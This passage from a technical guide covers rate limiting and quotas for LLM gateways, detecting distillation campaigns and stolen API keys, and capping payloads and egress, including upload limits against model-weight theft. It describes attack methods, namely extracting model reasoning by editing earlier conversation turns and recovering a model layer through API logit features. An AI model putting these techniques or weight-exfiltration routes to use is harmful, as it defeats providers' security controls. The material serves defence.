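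If a caller doesn't limit the length of the answer, Bedrock reserves enough tokens for the longest answer the model can write. In an example from AWS's *tpm rpm quota monitoring dashboard for amazon bedrock*, a 1,000-token prompt to a Claude Sonnet model reserves 65,000 tokens, although the answer is only 100 tokens long. A module can prevent this by adding a modest limit to any request that lacks one.

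Anthropic counts output tokens only as the model produces them, so setting a high maximum output length does not use up the limit. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint* describes a stricter rule on another Bedrock endpoint. If a customer's output quota runs out during a response, the model stops, and the customer receives a partial answer with a code that gives the reason. An application that ignores the code may treat the partial answer as complete.

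### Counters shared between servers

A large module runs as several copies on different servers, which usually share their counters in a fast database such as Redis. If four copies each enforced the full limit separately, a caller could use up to four times the limit. If each copy enforced a quarter of the limit, a caller whose requests mostly reached the same copy would be blocked before reaching the full limit.

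When copies of the module share a counter, a race can occur in which one copy overwrites another's update. In Guan's example, two copies read a counter at 31, each adds one, and both write back 32, although the correct total is 33. To prevent this, the module can send the database a script that reads, checks and updates the counter in a single step that no other script can interrupt. Kosorin and colleagues check all their request and token buckets in one such script. Across 88,000 checks, the script's median time was 1.5 milliseconds and its 99th percentile was 9 milliseconds.

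A busy module can avoid that delay by counting locally and reporting totals in batches, but some requests can then exceed the limit. If a caller sends 500 requests a second and the copies report every 200 milliseconds, about 100 requests can pass before the shared total includes them. Guan cites the data company Databricks, which accepted temporary overshoot in return for a tenfold improvement in its slowest response times.

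The shared database can also lose counts. Redis Cluster, the version of Redis that spreads data over several machines, confirms a write before copying it to a backup, so a crash before the copy erases recent usage. Guan argues that losing a few counts is better than refusing all traffic. This is reasonable for per-minute limits, which recover quickly, but a monthly budget would stay wrong for the rest of the month. A module should be able to rebuild its spending counters from permanent usage records.

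The module by Kosorin and colleagues lets calls through unchecked when it cannot reach the database. The provider's own rate limit still applies to those calls, but no spending limit does unless the company has also set one with the provider, as Anthropic allows.

### Cancelled responses and lost reservations

A caller who disconnects halfway through a response has still used the tokens generated so far. If the module deducts usage from the caller's quota only when it receives the provider's final usage figures, a caller can avoid the deduction by disconnecting just before the end. The module should count tokens as they pass and deduct that count when a caller disconnects. It should also close its own connection to the provider so that the model does not keep generating a response no one will receive.

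A crash can prevent a reservation from being refunded. In a token bucket the error disappears as the bucket refills, but budgets and concurrency limits do not refill. A lost $2 reservation would reduce a monthly budget until the month ended, so each reservation needs an expiry time. Guan's concurrency limiter stores an identifier and start time for each active request, removes the entry when the request ends, and discards entries that are too old. The expiry time must be longer than the longest legitimate request. With a ten-minute expiry, a 30-minute voice call would stop counting toward the concurrency limit after ten minutes.

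### Refusals and retries

When a caller exceeds a rate limit, the module should return HTTP status 429, "Too Many Requests", with a Retry-After header that gives the number of seconds to wait. For a token bucket, the wait is the shortfall divided by the refill rate. In the worked example, the wait is (28,000 − 19,000) / 1,000 = 9 seconds.

If fifty callers receive the same waiting time, they may all retry at once. OpenAI advises its customers to treat the time as a minimum and add a small random delay. If the response gives no time, callers usually start with a short delay, such as a second, and double it after each failure, up to a fixed number of attempts.

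Careless retries make a quota shortage worse. OpenAI counts unsuccessful requests towards a customer's per-minute limit, so a program that keeps resending a request stays locked out. Retries in different layers also multiply. If a software library makes three attempts per call and the application calls it four times, one request becomes twelve, so only one layer should retry. OpenAI also warns against automatically repeating a request once the application has started using its output. An agent that has already acted on part of a response could otherwise repeat the action.

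A provider can refuse a request even when the caller is well under its rate limit. An organisation that reaches Anthropic's monthly spending cap gets a 429 error with no retry time, and normally has to wait until the next month or request a higher cap. Anthropic also limits how fast usage can grow, so a bulk job that starts suddenly can get a 429. A module's errors should make clear which limit the caller hit, whether the module or the provider set it, and whether waiting will help.

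Where a program waits also matters, because many companies run background jobs in a fixed number of worker slots, and a job that waits inside its slot keeps other jobs from using it. Kosorin and colleagues' design releases the slot and sets a timer instead. In a test with six tenants (teams or customers sharing one service), the design as a whole cut the average time a call occupied a slot from 709 to 259 milliseconds.

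When a provider returns a 429 error, some gateways stop sending requests to that model for a while, so one tenant's burst can block everyone else. *Cooldown Landmines* (2026) proposes pausing only the tenant that triggered the 429, while still pausing all tenants after other errors. But tenants that share one provider quota will then keep sending requests that fail.

### Fairness between tenants

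Quotas limit each tenant's usage, but they do not determine whose requests go first when total demand exceeds what the provider or server can handle. The simplest policy is to give every tenant a fixed share of capacity, which protects small tenants but leaves some of it unused whenever a tenant is idle.

Fair queueing, a method from computer networking, gives idle tenants' shares to those with work waiting. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, adapted it to language models. Their scheduler, the Virtual Token Counter, runs inside the software that serves the model and works as follows:

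1. It keeps a counter of the service that each tenant has received, with a weight for input tokens and usually a higher one for output tokens.
2. When the server has room, it picks the tenant with the lowest counter among those waiting, starts that tenant's oldest request and adds the cost of the prompt to the counter.
3. It adds the cost of output as the model writes each token, so it never needs to know the length in advance.
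4. When a tenant returns after a quiet period, it raises that tenant's counter to at least the lowest among the tenants already waiting. Without this step, a tenant who had been away for a week could monopolise the server while its counter caught up.

Sheng and colleagues proved a limit on how unfair the result can be. If two tenants always have requests waiting, the service they receive never differs by more than twice the weighted size of the longest prompt or twice the weighted number of output tokens that fit in the server's memory, whichever is larger. With weights of 1 for input and 2 for output, and room for 10,000 tokens, the difference is at most 40,000 weighted tokens, however long the tenants compete. They also proved that no scheduler can guarantee a difference below 20,000 in this case if it keeps the server busy and never interrupts a request.

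Later researchers have mostly questioned whether tokens are the right measure of service. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) points out that a server saves work by handling requests with the same opening text together, a saving the Virtual Token Counter does not account for. *Equinox* (2025) uses separate counters for users' interests and the server's resources, because the two can conflict. *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (2026) gives a fair scheduler with a proven minimum throughput, even when output lengths are unknown in advance, though the guarantee weakens as length predictions get worse.

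Cunningham moves the decision from the serving software to the gateway. Some tenants build up a "debt" when they receive less than their entitlement, and this debt later raises their priority. In an overload test, the gateway slowed low-priority traffic and kept protected tenants' 99th-percentile latency below 1.2 seconds, compared with more than 19 seconds without admission control.

A company that buys from an outside provider cannot change the provider's scheduler, but its module can control which requests it sends. Kosorin and colleagues compare tenants by whichever limit each uses most heavily. Under limits of 60 requests and 12,000 tokens a second, an 800-token request uses 1.7% of one second's request limit and 6.7% of its token limit, so it counts as 6.7%. An 80-token request uses 1.7% and 0.7%, so it counts as 1.7%. When one tenant sent large requests and two sent small ones, ordinary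 retries gave the large-request tenant 1.76 times its fair share and the others about half of theirs. The new method gave the large-request tenant 0.99 times its fair share and the others about 0.80 times theirs.

In another test, where requests were the scarce resource, the method made high-priority calls about eight times faster at the 95th percentile but reduced total throughput by about 10%. All these results come from a simulated provider with fixed limits. The method also assumes that nobody else uses the same provider account, so a single application that bypasses the module would make its calculations wrong. A person with ten accounts also gets ten shares, as with any scheme for sharing between accounts.

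### PayPal's budgets

PayPal's gateway does not store a separate running total for each budget. For each person, it records only how much they have spent on each model in the current day, week and month, in millionths of a dollar. A budget rule then names the models it covers, a period and an amount. Sasidharan and colleagues call the share of the budget that a person has used its utilisation:

utilisation = (sum of the person's spending in the period on every model the rule covers) / (the rule's amount)

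A rule can cover one model or all models with a certain tag, such as a vendor or "open-weight". Suppose an engineer has spent $60 this month on one proprietary model, $30 on another and $20 on an open-weight model. Under a limit of $100 a month for proprietary models, utilisation is 90 / 100 = 0.9. Under a limit of $200 a month for all models, it is 110 / 200 = 0.55. When utilisation reaches 1, a blocking rule stops requests to the models it covers. The engineer can therefore use up the proprietary budget and keep working on the open-weight model.

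Because the gateway calculates utilisation for each request, a new rule also applies to money already spent. If an administrator sets an $80 limit on proprietary models on the 20th, when the engineer has already spent $90 on them, utilisation is 90 / 80 = 1.125 and the gateway blocks the engineer's next request to a proprietary model. If each budget had its own counter, the new one would start at zero and allow another $80. PayPal's method also avoids recalculating old records when someone adds a tag or reorganises the budgets. Price changes do not affect past spending, since the counters hold the cost at the time of each request.

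A badly chosen rule can block many people as soon as it takes effect. Administrators can use shadow mode to avoid this, and they can also calculate in advance how a draft rule would affect current spending.

A typical rule sends a warning email at 90% of the quota and blocks requests at 100%. A block lasts until the period ends or someone changes the rule. PayPal can also pause a person's access for a fixed time, at most once per rule and period, which interrupts a runaway program without stopping the person's work for the rest of the month. Response headers include the current utilisation, and coding tools display it while people work.

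These budgets apply to employees, including those who work through an internal platform. A platform can also cap the total cost of one workflow across everyone who uses it.

The gateway adds each request's cost to the total only when the response ends, so an agent with 50 requests running, each costing up to 50 cents, can exceed its budget by as much as $25. Reserving the maximum cost of each request would prevent this, but would also block some people who still had money left. The overshoot is tolerable for a monthly budget of several hundred dollars but not for a daily limit of $10.

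### Choosing the first limit

The best starting point is a few weeks of usage records for each caller, including the busiest minutes. Averages hide bursts, since a caller who uses 60,000 tokens in one minute and none for the rest of the hour averages only 1,000 a minute. For this reason, Anthropic's usage charts show the highest per-minute figure in each hour next to the limit.

The refill rate r should be somewhat above a caller's sustained use in busy periods, and the capacity B can then be calculated from the bound B + rT. Suppose a team normally uses 30,000 tokens a minute, but a job each morning uses 200,000, spread evenly over one minute. With r at 1,000 tokens a second, the bucket gains 60,000 tokens during that minute, so B must be at least 140,000 for the job to run without refusals. If the module reserves output, the calculation should use the reserved amounts, which are larger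 than actual use.

The callers' limits can add up to more than the provider's limit, as long as the callers rarely peak at the same time. A spending limit should also reflect how much the company is willing to lose. If the heaviest legitimate user spends $18 a day, a daily limit of $50 leaves plenty of room and keeps the loss from a runaway program small.

Once the limit has been through a trial in shadow mode and is in force, the pattern of refusals shows what to change:

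| Pattern | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Many callers get refusals in short bursts, then succeed | Capacity is too small | Raise B |
| Refusals continue through ordinary working hours | The sustained rate is too low | Raise r |
| Callers get refusals while their actual use is low | They reserve much more output than they need | Lower the maximum response length |
| The provider refuses requests that the module admitted | The module's limits are too loose, or some traffic bypasses it | Lower the limits or find the other traffic |
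| Nobody comes near the limit for months | The limit is too loose to stop a runaway program early | Lower it towards the observed peak |
| Someone discovers a runaway program from the bill | The spending limit is too high or missing | Add a daily limit and an earlier warning |

When one caller needs a higher limit, the increase should apply only to that caller. PayPal has three quota tiers, and eligible employees can move themselves up through an internal request system. These upgrades expire automatically, so a short project does not leave someone with a permanently high limit.

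## Detecting abuse spread over many accounts or stolen keys

A quota applies to one account or one key. Someone who controls a thousand accounts therefore has a thousand quotas, and someone who steals a key gets its owner's quota and payment history. Each request can look normal, so a module has to compare activity across accounts and over time to detect this abuse.

### How little a per-account quota slows a large campaign

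The largest documented cases are distillation campaigns, in which AI companies collected answers from a competitor's model to train their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) attributes three such campaigns against its Claude models to Chinese companies. DeepSeek made more than 150,000 exchanges (requests with their responses), Moonshot AI more than 3.4 million and MiniMax more than 13 million. Together, the three campaigns made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

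The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. If Anthropic had capped every account at 100 exchanges a day, 24,000 accounts could still have made 2.4 million a day and finished in about a week. A cap of 10 a day would have stretched the work to 67 days but made the service useless to most paying customers.

Usage per account varied widely around the average. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so each made more than 3,400 exchanges on average. With a daily cap of 100 exchanges per account, Moonshot would have needed over a month to make the same number, unless it opened more accounts.

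Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The largest was Alibaba's, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. An earlier count of Alibaba's activity, which partly overlaps that one, comes from a letter to two US senators that eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes. Where Anthropic gave both accounts and dates, the daily average per account is easy to work out:

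| Activity | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarding its own customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |

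A legitimate customer's coding agent can make 200 calls in an afternoon, so no cap that such a customer would tolerate could have stopped an account making 6, 13 or 26 a day. Alibaba's busiest day is the exception, because a daily cap of 100 would have limited those 3,500 accounts to 350,000 exchanges, and Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts to keep up its pace. A quota makes a campaign more expensive, since the operator must create and pay for more accounts, but it does not limit its size. In February Anthropic described a single reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

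### How far to trust the accusations

The counts come from Anthropic's own logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It has not published the request metadata on which it bases most of its attributions.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that OpenAI and Google said in February that they had been victims too, and that Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries. On September 8 the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models they copied. It says the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory offers no direct evidence that the state directed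 them.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, and a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's translation of its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

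The most specific reply concerns Kimi K3, a model that White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building by drawing on Anthropic's Fable. Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, answered that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, which would have left 15 days for research, distillation, training and release, according to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* (2026). In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that outside researchers also said the claim lacked evidence. However, eWeek dates a restriction on Fable 5 to June 12, so the model already existed by then, which weakens Xia's argument. Xia's reply also doesn't address older Claude models.

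Most of this dispute is about who ran the accounts and what they did with the answers, neither of which affects the arithmetic about quotas.

### How a provider links accounts

A provider looks for things that separate customers would rarely share. Anthropic and the three agencies describe several such signals, and each also has innocent explanations:

| Signal | What the campaigns did | Honest customers who look similar |
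|---|---|---|
| Payment | Used the same payment methods for many accounts | A company that pays for all its staff with one card |
| Network | Sent traffic through the same addresses or proxies | Students behind one university address |
| Timing | Sent synchronised traffic from many accounts | Unrelated jobs that all start on the hour |
| Repeated prompts | Sent tens of thousands of variations of one prompt | Customers of the same app or coding tool |
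| Move to a new model | Redirected traffic within a day of a release | Testers who try every model on its first day |
| Early heavy use | Ran new accounts at their maximum immediately | A company moving an existing service from another provider |

The fourth and fifth signals are the hardest for a campaign to hide because it needs many answers of a particular kind from the best model available. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

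A campaign's prompts may differ by a few words, so an exact comparison can miss repeats. One common method splits each prompt into overlapping runs of, say, five words, then divides the number of runs two prompts share by the total number of distinct runs in the two prompts. If they share 80 of 100 distinct runs, their similarity is 0.8. Comparing every pair among millions of prompts is impractical, so large systems first sort prompts by short fingerprints and compare only those whose fingerprints are similar.

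The provider can then combine the signals into a single score. Suppose it gives two accounts 5 points for a shared payment card, 2 for similar prompts, 1 for a shared network address and 1 for synchronised timing, and links them if they score at least 6. Two students in the same building who use the same coding tool score 3 and stay separate. Two accounts with the same card and the same prompt template score 7 and are linked.

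Links also join accounts indirectly. If A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in one group, so a single false match can merge two large groups of honest customers. The provider should require several links before it merges groups, and have a person review any large merger. Once it is confident that the accounts in a group belong together, it can apply a single quota to the group. A thousand accounts limited to 100 exchanges a day each can make 100,000 in total, and a group quota of 5,000 cuts that by 95%.

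Campaigns try to hide the links between their accounts. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a group of linked accounts may belong to a reseller with several customers rather than to one company.

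Resellers also mix campaign traffic with requests from unrelated people. In one case, Anthropic traced one account's logins to proxies also used by a banned account farm. The account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

Linking works poorly when the requests come from real users. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax ran its own reseller through a shell company. People wrote those prompts for their own purposes, so the prompts shared no template or narrow subject. The provider has to find the reseller instead.

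This trade should also concern companies that buy access through intermediaries. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, including some that contained internal code and working credentials. A company's module can check that a request goes to an approved provider, but it cannot control where that provider sends it next.

### What to do about a suspicious group

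Banning accounts one at a time is ineffective because the operator replaces each one and learns what the provider can detect. Anthropic instead tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting against all of them, but the operator keeps collecting answers during the investigation.

Even an accurate detector can harm many honest customers, because abusers are a small minority. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent. A detector that catches 95% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would flag 22,800 fraudulent accounts and almost 100,000 honest ones, so about four out of five flagged accounts would be honest. The false-positive rate (the share of honest accounts that the detector wrongly flags) would have to fall to about 0.23% for honest accounts to make up only half of those flagged.

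The response should therefore depend on the strength of the evidence. A lower limit on the group, or a request to verify identity, delays an honest customer but lets them regain normal access. Anthropic can require verification when its systems detect signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. It blocks requests and bans accounts immediately only when it is confident that they are part of a campaign or other unauthorised use.

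Location alone is weak evidence of abuse. Most of Moonshot's 5,380 accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, but OpenAI and Google legally sell AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to the Taiwanese outlet 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026).

The three agencies also recommend altering answers to suspected distillers, which is more controversial. SecureWorld describes the options as shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, or variations in style. The provider would not tell the account holder, because a distiller who knew could switch to another account. The advisory says providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, which assumes that providers can recognise these users.

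The Next Web objects that every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and has no way to know. This is a serious drawback, because customers who don't know their answers have changed cannot complain, as they could about a ban, and the provider never learns of its mistake. A provider that uses this method should restrict it to groups with strong evidence from several signals and have staff review each case after a set time. An ordinary company has no reason to use it on its own employees, since its module already identifies them.

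A campaign banned by one provider may also move to another. Anthropic says that Z.ai gave up trying to collect Fable's answers about cybersecurity because of the model's safeguards, then turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's leading model. Providers therefore gain from sharing what they find. 台灣產經新聞網 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are cooperating on detection through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

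### Changing what the API returns

Some copying takes so few requests that neither quotas nor account linking would stop it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed this by recovering one layer of commercial models through their public API, the interface programs use to call a model.

In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a large matrix to get a score for each of the tens of thousands of tokens it might write next. Because every list of scores comes from only h numbers, at most h such lists can be linearly independent, however many prompts a caller sends. The researchers collected scores for more than h prompts and counted the independent lists to find h. They also calculated the matrix from the same data, except for a change of coordinates that can't be determined from the scores.

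They recovered the whole final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in API charges, and found that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found h for the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost less than $2,000. These results revealed design details that OpenAI had kept secret, though one layer is not enough to run a model.

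A spending limit would not have helped, because a $20 bill is well within most customers' normal spending. The method depended on two API features. One returned probabilities for the most likely next tokens, and the other let callers raise or lower the score of any token. Together they exposed scores that the API would otherwise have hidden. After the researchers disclosed the problem, OpenAI stopped callers from combining the features this way, and Google also changed its API. Slower methods that did not need the probabilities remained possible, but they took many more queries, so rate limits are more useful against them.

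Providers have since taken the same approach to distillation. A model's written reasoning is valuable training data because it shows a method as well as an answer. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which Anthropic says makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. Since Fable 5.1, new API accounts also cannot edit the parts of a conversation that come before Claude's reasoning. Such edits are a common way to make the model reveal its reasoning.

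Quotas would have done little to stop the preparation for one such campaign. An unnamed company sent just over 12,000 requests, each testing a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. If the company had spread the tests over 1,000 accounts, each account would have sent only about 12 requests.

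Restricting a feature also affects its honest users. Before removing it, a provider can check its logs to see how many customers rely on the feature, and perhaps keep it for those who verify their identity.

### How quickly thieves use exposed keys

A thief with a stolen key does not need to set up an account or payment details. Anthropic says the resellers behind distillation campaigns often use keys stolen from legitimate companies. Requests made with such a key appear to come from an established customer, so checks on new accounts don't apply to them.

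The security company Entro deliberately published working AWS keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. Cabra reports in *LLMjacking in the Wild* that thieves first tried to use a key after 17 minutes on average, and after 9 minutes at the fastest. They began cautiously, with one looking up how much the account was spending and another checking nine times which models were available. They then tried hundreds of times to run models, but every attempt failed because Entro had restricted the keys' permissions.

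Keys stolen from a server can be used even sooner. *Compromised in 90 seconds*, a blog post by CyberDesserts (2026), describes a five-day test in May with decoy AI servers. Thieves checked most of the AWS keys they took within 90 seconds of stealing them. The test was small and measured the time from theft to first check, while Entro measured from publication.

The losses can be large. IBM's podcast episode *LLMjacking* describes a start-up whose bill rose from about $180 a month to $82,000 in two days. That is $41,000 a day, close to the estimate Cabra quotes that an undetected thief could spend $46,000 a day.

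A stolen key can also do harm without running up an alarming bill. According to Anthropic, criminals in one series of break-ins stole AI keys from their victims' software vendors and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The attacks would have appeared in the provider's records under the key owner's name.

### Limiting the loss from a stolen key

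A spending cap on each key gives the most predictable protection. The start-up normally spent $6 a day, so even a cap of ten times that, $60 a day, would have limited the cost of two days of theft to about $120. At the theft's average rate of $28 a minute, an alert set at $60 would have gone off within about two minutes.

The cap has to use current spending totals. IBM says that some thieves have exceeded usage caps. If a provider updates its totals only once an hour, a thief spending $28 a minute can exceed the cap by about $1,700 before it takes effect. A module that counts tokens as they pass can block the thief much sooner, but only for requests that go through it. A company should also set a cap with the provider to cover a thief who bypasses the module and uses the provider's key directly.

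Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. A 15-minute credential would have expired before the average first attempt in Entro's test, but not before the fastest. If a credential is stolen within 90 seconds of its creation, its short lifetime matters less than its spending rate. A thief can take at most $120 with a credential that lasts an hour and is capped at $2 a minute. Neither limit helps if the thief controls the machine that requests new credentials, because that machine will keep getting them.

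Each application should have its own key, with access only to the models it uses. The company can then withdraw one key without stopping the other applications. An application that only summarises letters does not need to list models or read the company's bill, so its key should allow neither, and any attempt should trigger an alert.

Provider keys should exist only inside the module. If they do, any use of a key from another network address is unauthorised and a clear sign of theft. Many providers let customers restrict a key to certain addresses, which blocks such use. Where that option is missing, the company can compare the provider's usage records with its own every hour. If the module recorded 40 million tokens and the provider billed 55 million, either someone used 15 million tokens without going through the module or one of the counts is wrong.

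Spending alerts would probably miss a careful thief like the one who used a key for three weeks. Other changes may reveal the theft, such as requests from a new country, activity at night, calls to a model the application has never used, or prompts unlike its usual template. If an application has sent the same standing instructions for six months and then sends different ones, either someone updated it or someone stole its key, and its owner can say which.

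A company can also plant canaries, unique fake secrets that reveal a theft when someone uses them. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) put decoy AWS keys in configuration files on a set of decoy servers. When a thief tries one in AWS, the researcher gets an alert and can look up the thief's network address and what else they did on the server. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a canary, so false alarms are rare. If someone uses a canary stored next to real keys on a production server, the owner has a strong reason to replace all of those keys at once.

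If a canary stored with a key is used, or the key appears at an unknown address, the evidence is clear enough for the module to act automatically, and it should ask the provider to revoke the key immediately. A doubling of spending or a new prompt template often has an innocent cause, so a short pause and a message to the application's owner are better than immediate revocation, which might stop a working service.

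## Capping payload size and total outbound traffic

A size cap on each request protects the servers from oversized inputs but does little against copying, because a thief can send the data in pieces. To slow the thief, the operator must also limit total outbound traffic.

### Caps on a single request

The module should run the checks that need the least computation first, because an attacker can overload it by triggering the more demanding ones. Counting bytes takes almost no computation, and the module can stop reading once the count passes the limit. It should count the bytes itself because the length stated in the request's header may be false or missing. It should decompress files or count their tokens only after the payload passes the byte check, because these steps take more computation.

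| Cap | What it stops | Legitimate work it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes received | Bodies that fill the module's memory | Scanned documents and photographs |
| Bytes after decompression | Small files that expand enormously | Spreadsheets and log files, which compress well |
| Input tokens | Prompts that tie up the model's memory or cost too much | Long contracts, large code repositories, long agent sessions |
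| Number and type of attachments | Floods of small files, and formats the module cannot inspect | Legal files with many exhibits, engineering drawings |
| Output tokens | Runaway answers and bulk copying through responses | Long translations and generated code |

The common gzip format can shrink very repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a 10 MB upload can expand to 10 GB. The module should decompress in small steps and stop at the size limit, because it can run out of memory if it expands the whole file before measuring it. Word documents and spreadsheets are compressed archives, and archives can contain other archives, so the module also needs a limit on nesting. Similarly, an image file of a few hundred kilobytes can hold a blank picture of 20,000 by 20,000 pixels, which takes up 1.2 GB once decoded, so the module should check an image's dimensions before decoding it.

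A request's size in bytes is a poor guide to its token count. English text averages about four bytes per token, so 200 KB of text is roughly 50,000 tokens, while a 200 KB photograph may use only one or two thousand. Applications also often send images and PDFs as base64, which encodes a file as plain characters and makes it a third larger. A byte cap that suits text will therefore block ordinary photographs, so the module needs separate caps for text and attachments.

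Some requests contain a link to a file, or the ID of a file uploaded earlier, instead of the file itself. A 300-byte request of this kind can make the model read 500 pages. The module therefore has to apply its caps to uploaded files at the time of upload, and either fetch and measure linked files or refuse links.

When a document is too long, the module should reject it with an error that gives its size and the limit. If the module cuts a 300-page contract to fit, the model will answer questions using only part of the text, and the user will not know. Unlike the module, the application can split the document sensibly, for instance by chapter.

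Caps work best when each application has its own. A service that summarises complaint letters may need 20,000 tokens and one PDF, while a coding agent may need 200,000 tokens and no PDFs. A single token cap for both would have to be at least 200,000, ten times what the letter service needs.

### Copying in pieces

If the module caps each payload at 200 KB, moving a 100 MB database through it takes 500 requests, or just over 8 minutes at 60 requests a minute. Cutting the cap to 20 KB raises the time to 83 minutes, but also blocks most documents longer than about seven pages.

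A cumulative cap limits the total data each caller can move over time. With a cap of 2 MB a day, moving a 100 MB database takes 50 days, whatever the size of each request. A card number or password is small enough to pass any practical size cap, so small secrets need screening.

Two megabytes is about 500,000 tokens of English, which is enough for most office workers but not for a coding agent. Applications usually resend the whole conversation with every new message. If a conversation has 50 turns and each adds 10 KB, the application sends 12.75 MB in total, although only 500 KB of it is new. Because resending the same text to the same provider discloses nothing more, the module can store a short fingerprint of each message and count only messages that caller has not sent before.

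A thief who needs 50 days to send a database through one account needs only two days with 25 accounts, so the module should also have cumulative caps for each application and for the whole organisation. Compressing the database to a fifth of its size would cut the time for one account to 10 days. To make this harder, the module can refuse long runs of encoded characters whose contents it cannot read, at least from applications that have no reason to send them.

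The delay is useful only if someone acts during it. When a caller reaches the daily cap seven days in a row, a person should find out whether the caller is copying something or needs a higher cap.

### Why model weights suit an egress limit

Model weights are far larger than anything else a provider's servers normally send. Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2024 that this makes them easier to protect than most secrets. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes limiting the total data that leaves the servers running the model. The provider enforces the limit on the cable outside those servers, because a thief who had taken over all of them would still have to send the weights through it.

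This works only if the answers to customers fit under the limit. Greenblatt thought they might, at least for a developer's best model. If customers used a model very heavily, the developer would have good reason to spend more on training a better one, so the tokens a model generates in its lifetime should not vastly outnumber its training tokens. Under a common rule for efficient training, a model has about one parameter (one number in its weights) for every 20 training tokens. He therefore concluded that the total output would probably be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the weights, and perhaps about the same size.

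His worked example is a future model with 100 TB of weights that writes a 100,000-token book for each of 8 billion people. The books total 800 trillion tokens, or 3,200 TB at four bytes per token. That is 32 times the size of the weights, so the plan depends on compressing the text.

Greenblatt's method uses a weaker model whose theft would matter less. One copy runs inside the protected network and another runs outside. The inside copy assigns a probability to each token of the strong model's answer, and arithmetic coding then uses fewer bits for more probable tokens. A token with a probability of 50% takes one bit, and one with a probability of 97% takes about 0.04. The outside copy computes the same probabilities, so it can turn the bits back into text.

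At an average of 0.1 bits a token, the 8 billion books compress to 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. The 0.1-bit rate was optimistic. In an experiment with small open models, Redwood Research got below 1 bit a token but thought 0.1 unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit a token, the books take up 100 TB, as much as the weights. The provider can reduce outbound traffic further by not sending text that users never see, such as rejected drafts and hidden reasoning. Prompts do not count against the limit because they are inbound traffic.

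A meter on a cable appeals to security engineers because it is simple. It does not have to interpret the traffic, so it comes much closer than any screening tool to Anderson's standard of complete testing. Greenblatt suggested using several independent meters, some from different manufacturers in case one had a hidden flaw, and cables physically incapable of fast uploads.

Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that such limits could cheaply stop anyone from taking the weights without getting past the data centre's physical security. He gave about 60% to the weaker claim that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence. He noted that he was not a security expert and had not asked experts to review the post.

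### Anthropic's egress controls

In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls as part of a stricter security standard, ASL-3, and called them more experimental than its other new measures. To develop the controls, the company first had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which had already improved its ability to detect intrusions. It expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult to steal the model weights without being noticed first, even if its systems were otherwise badly compromised. It said it might eventually have to move the weights to airgapped networks, which have no outside connection.

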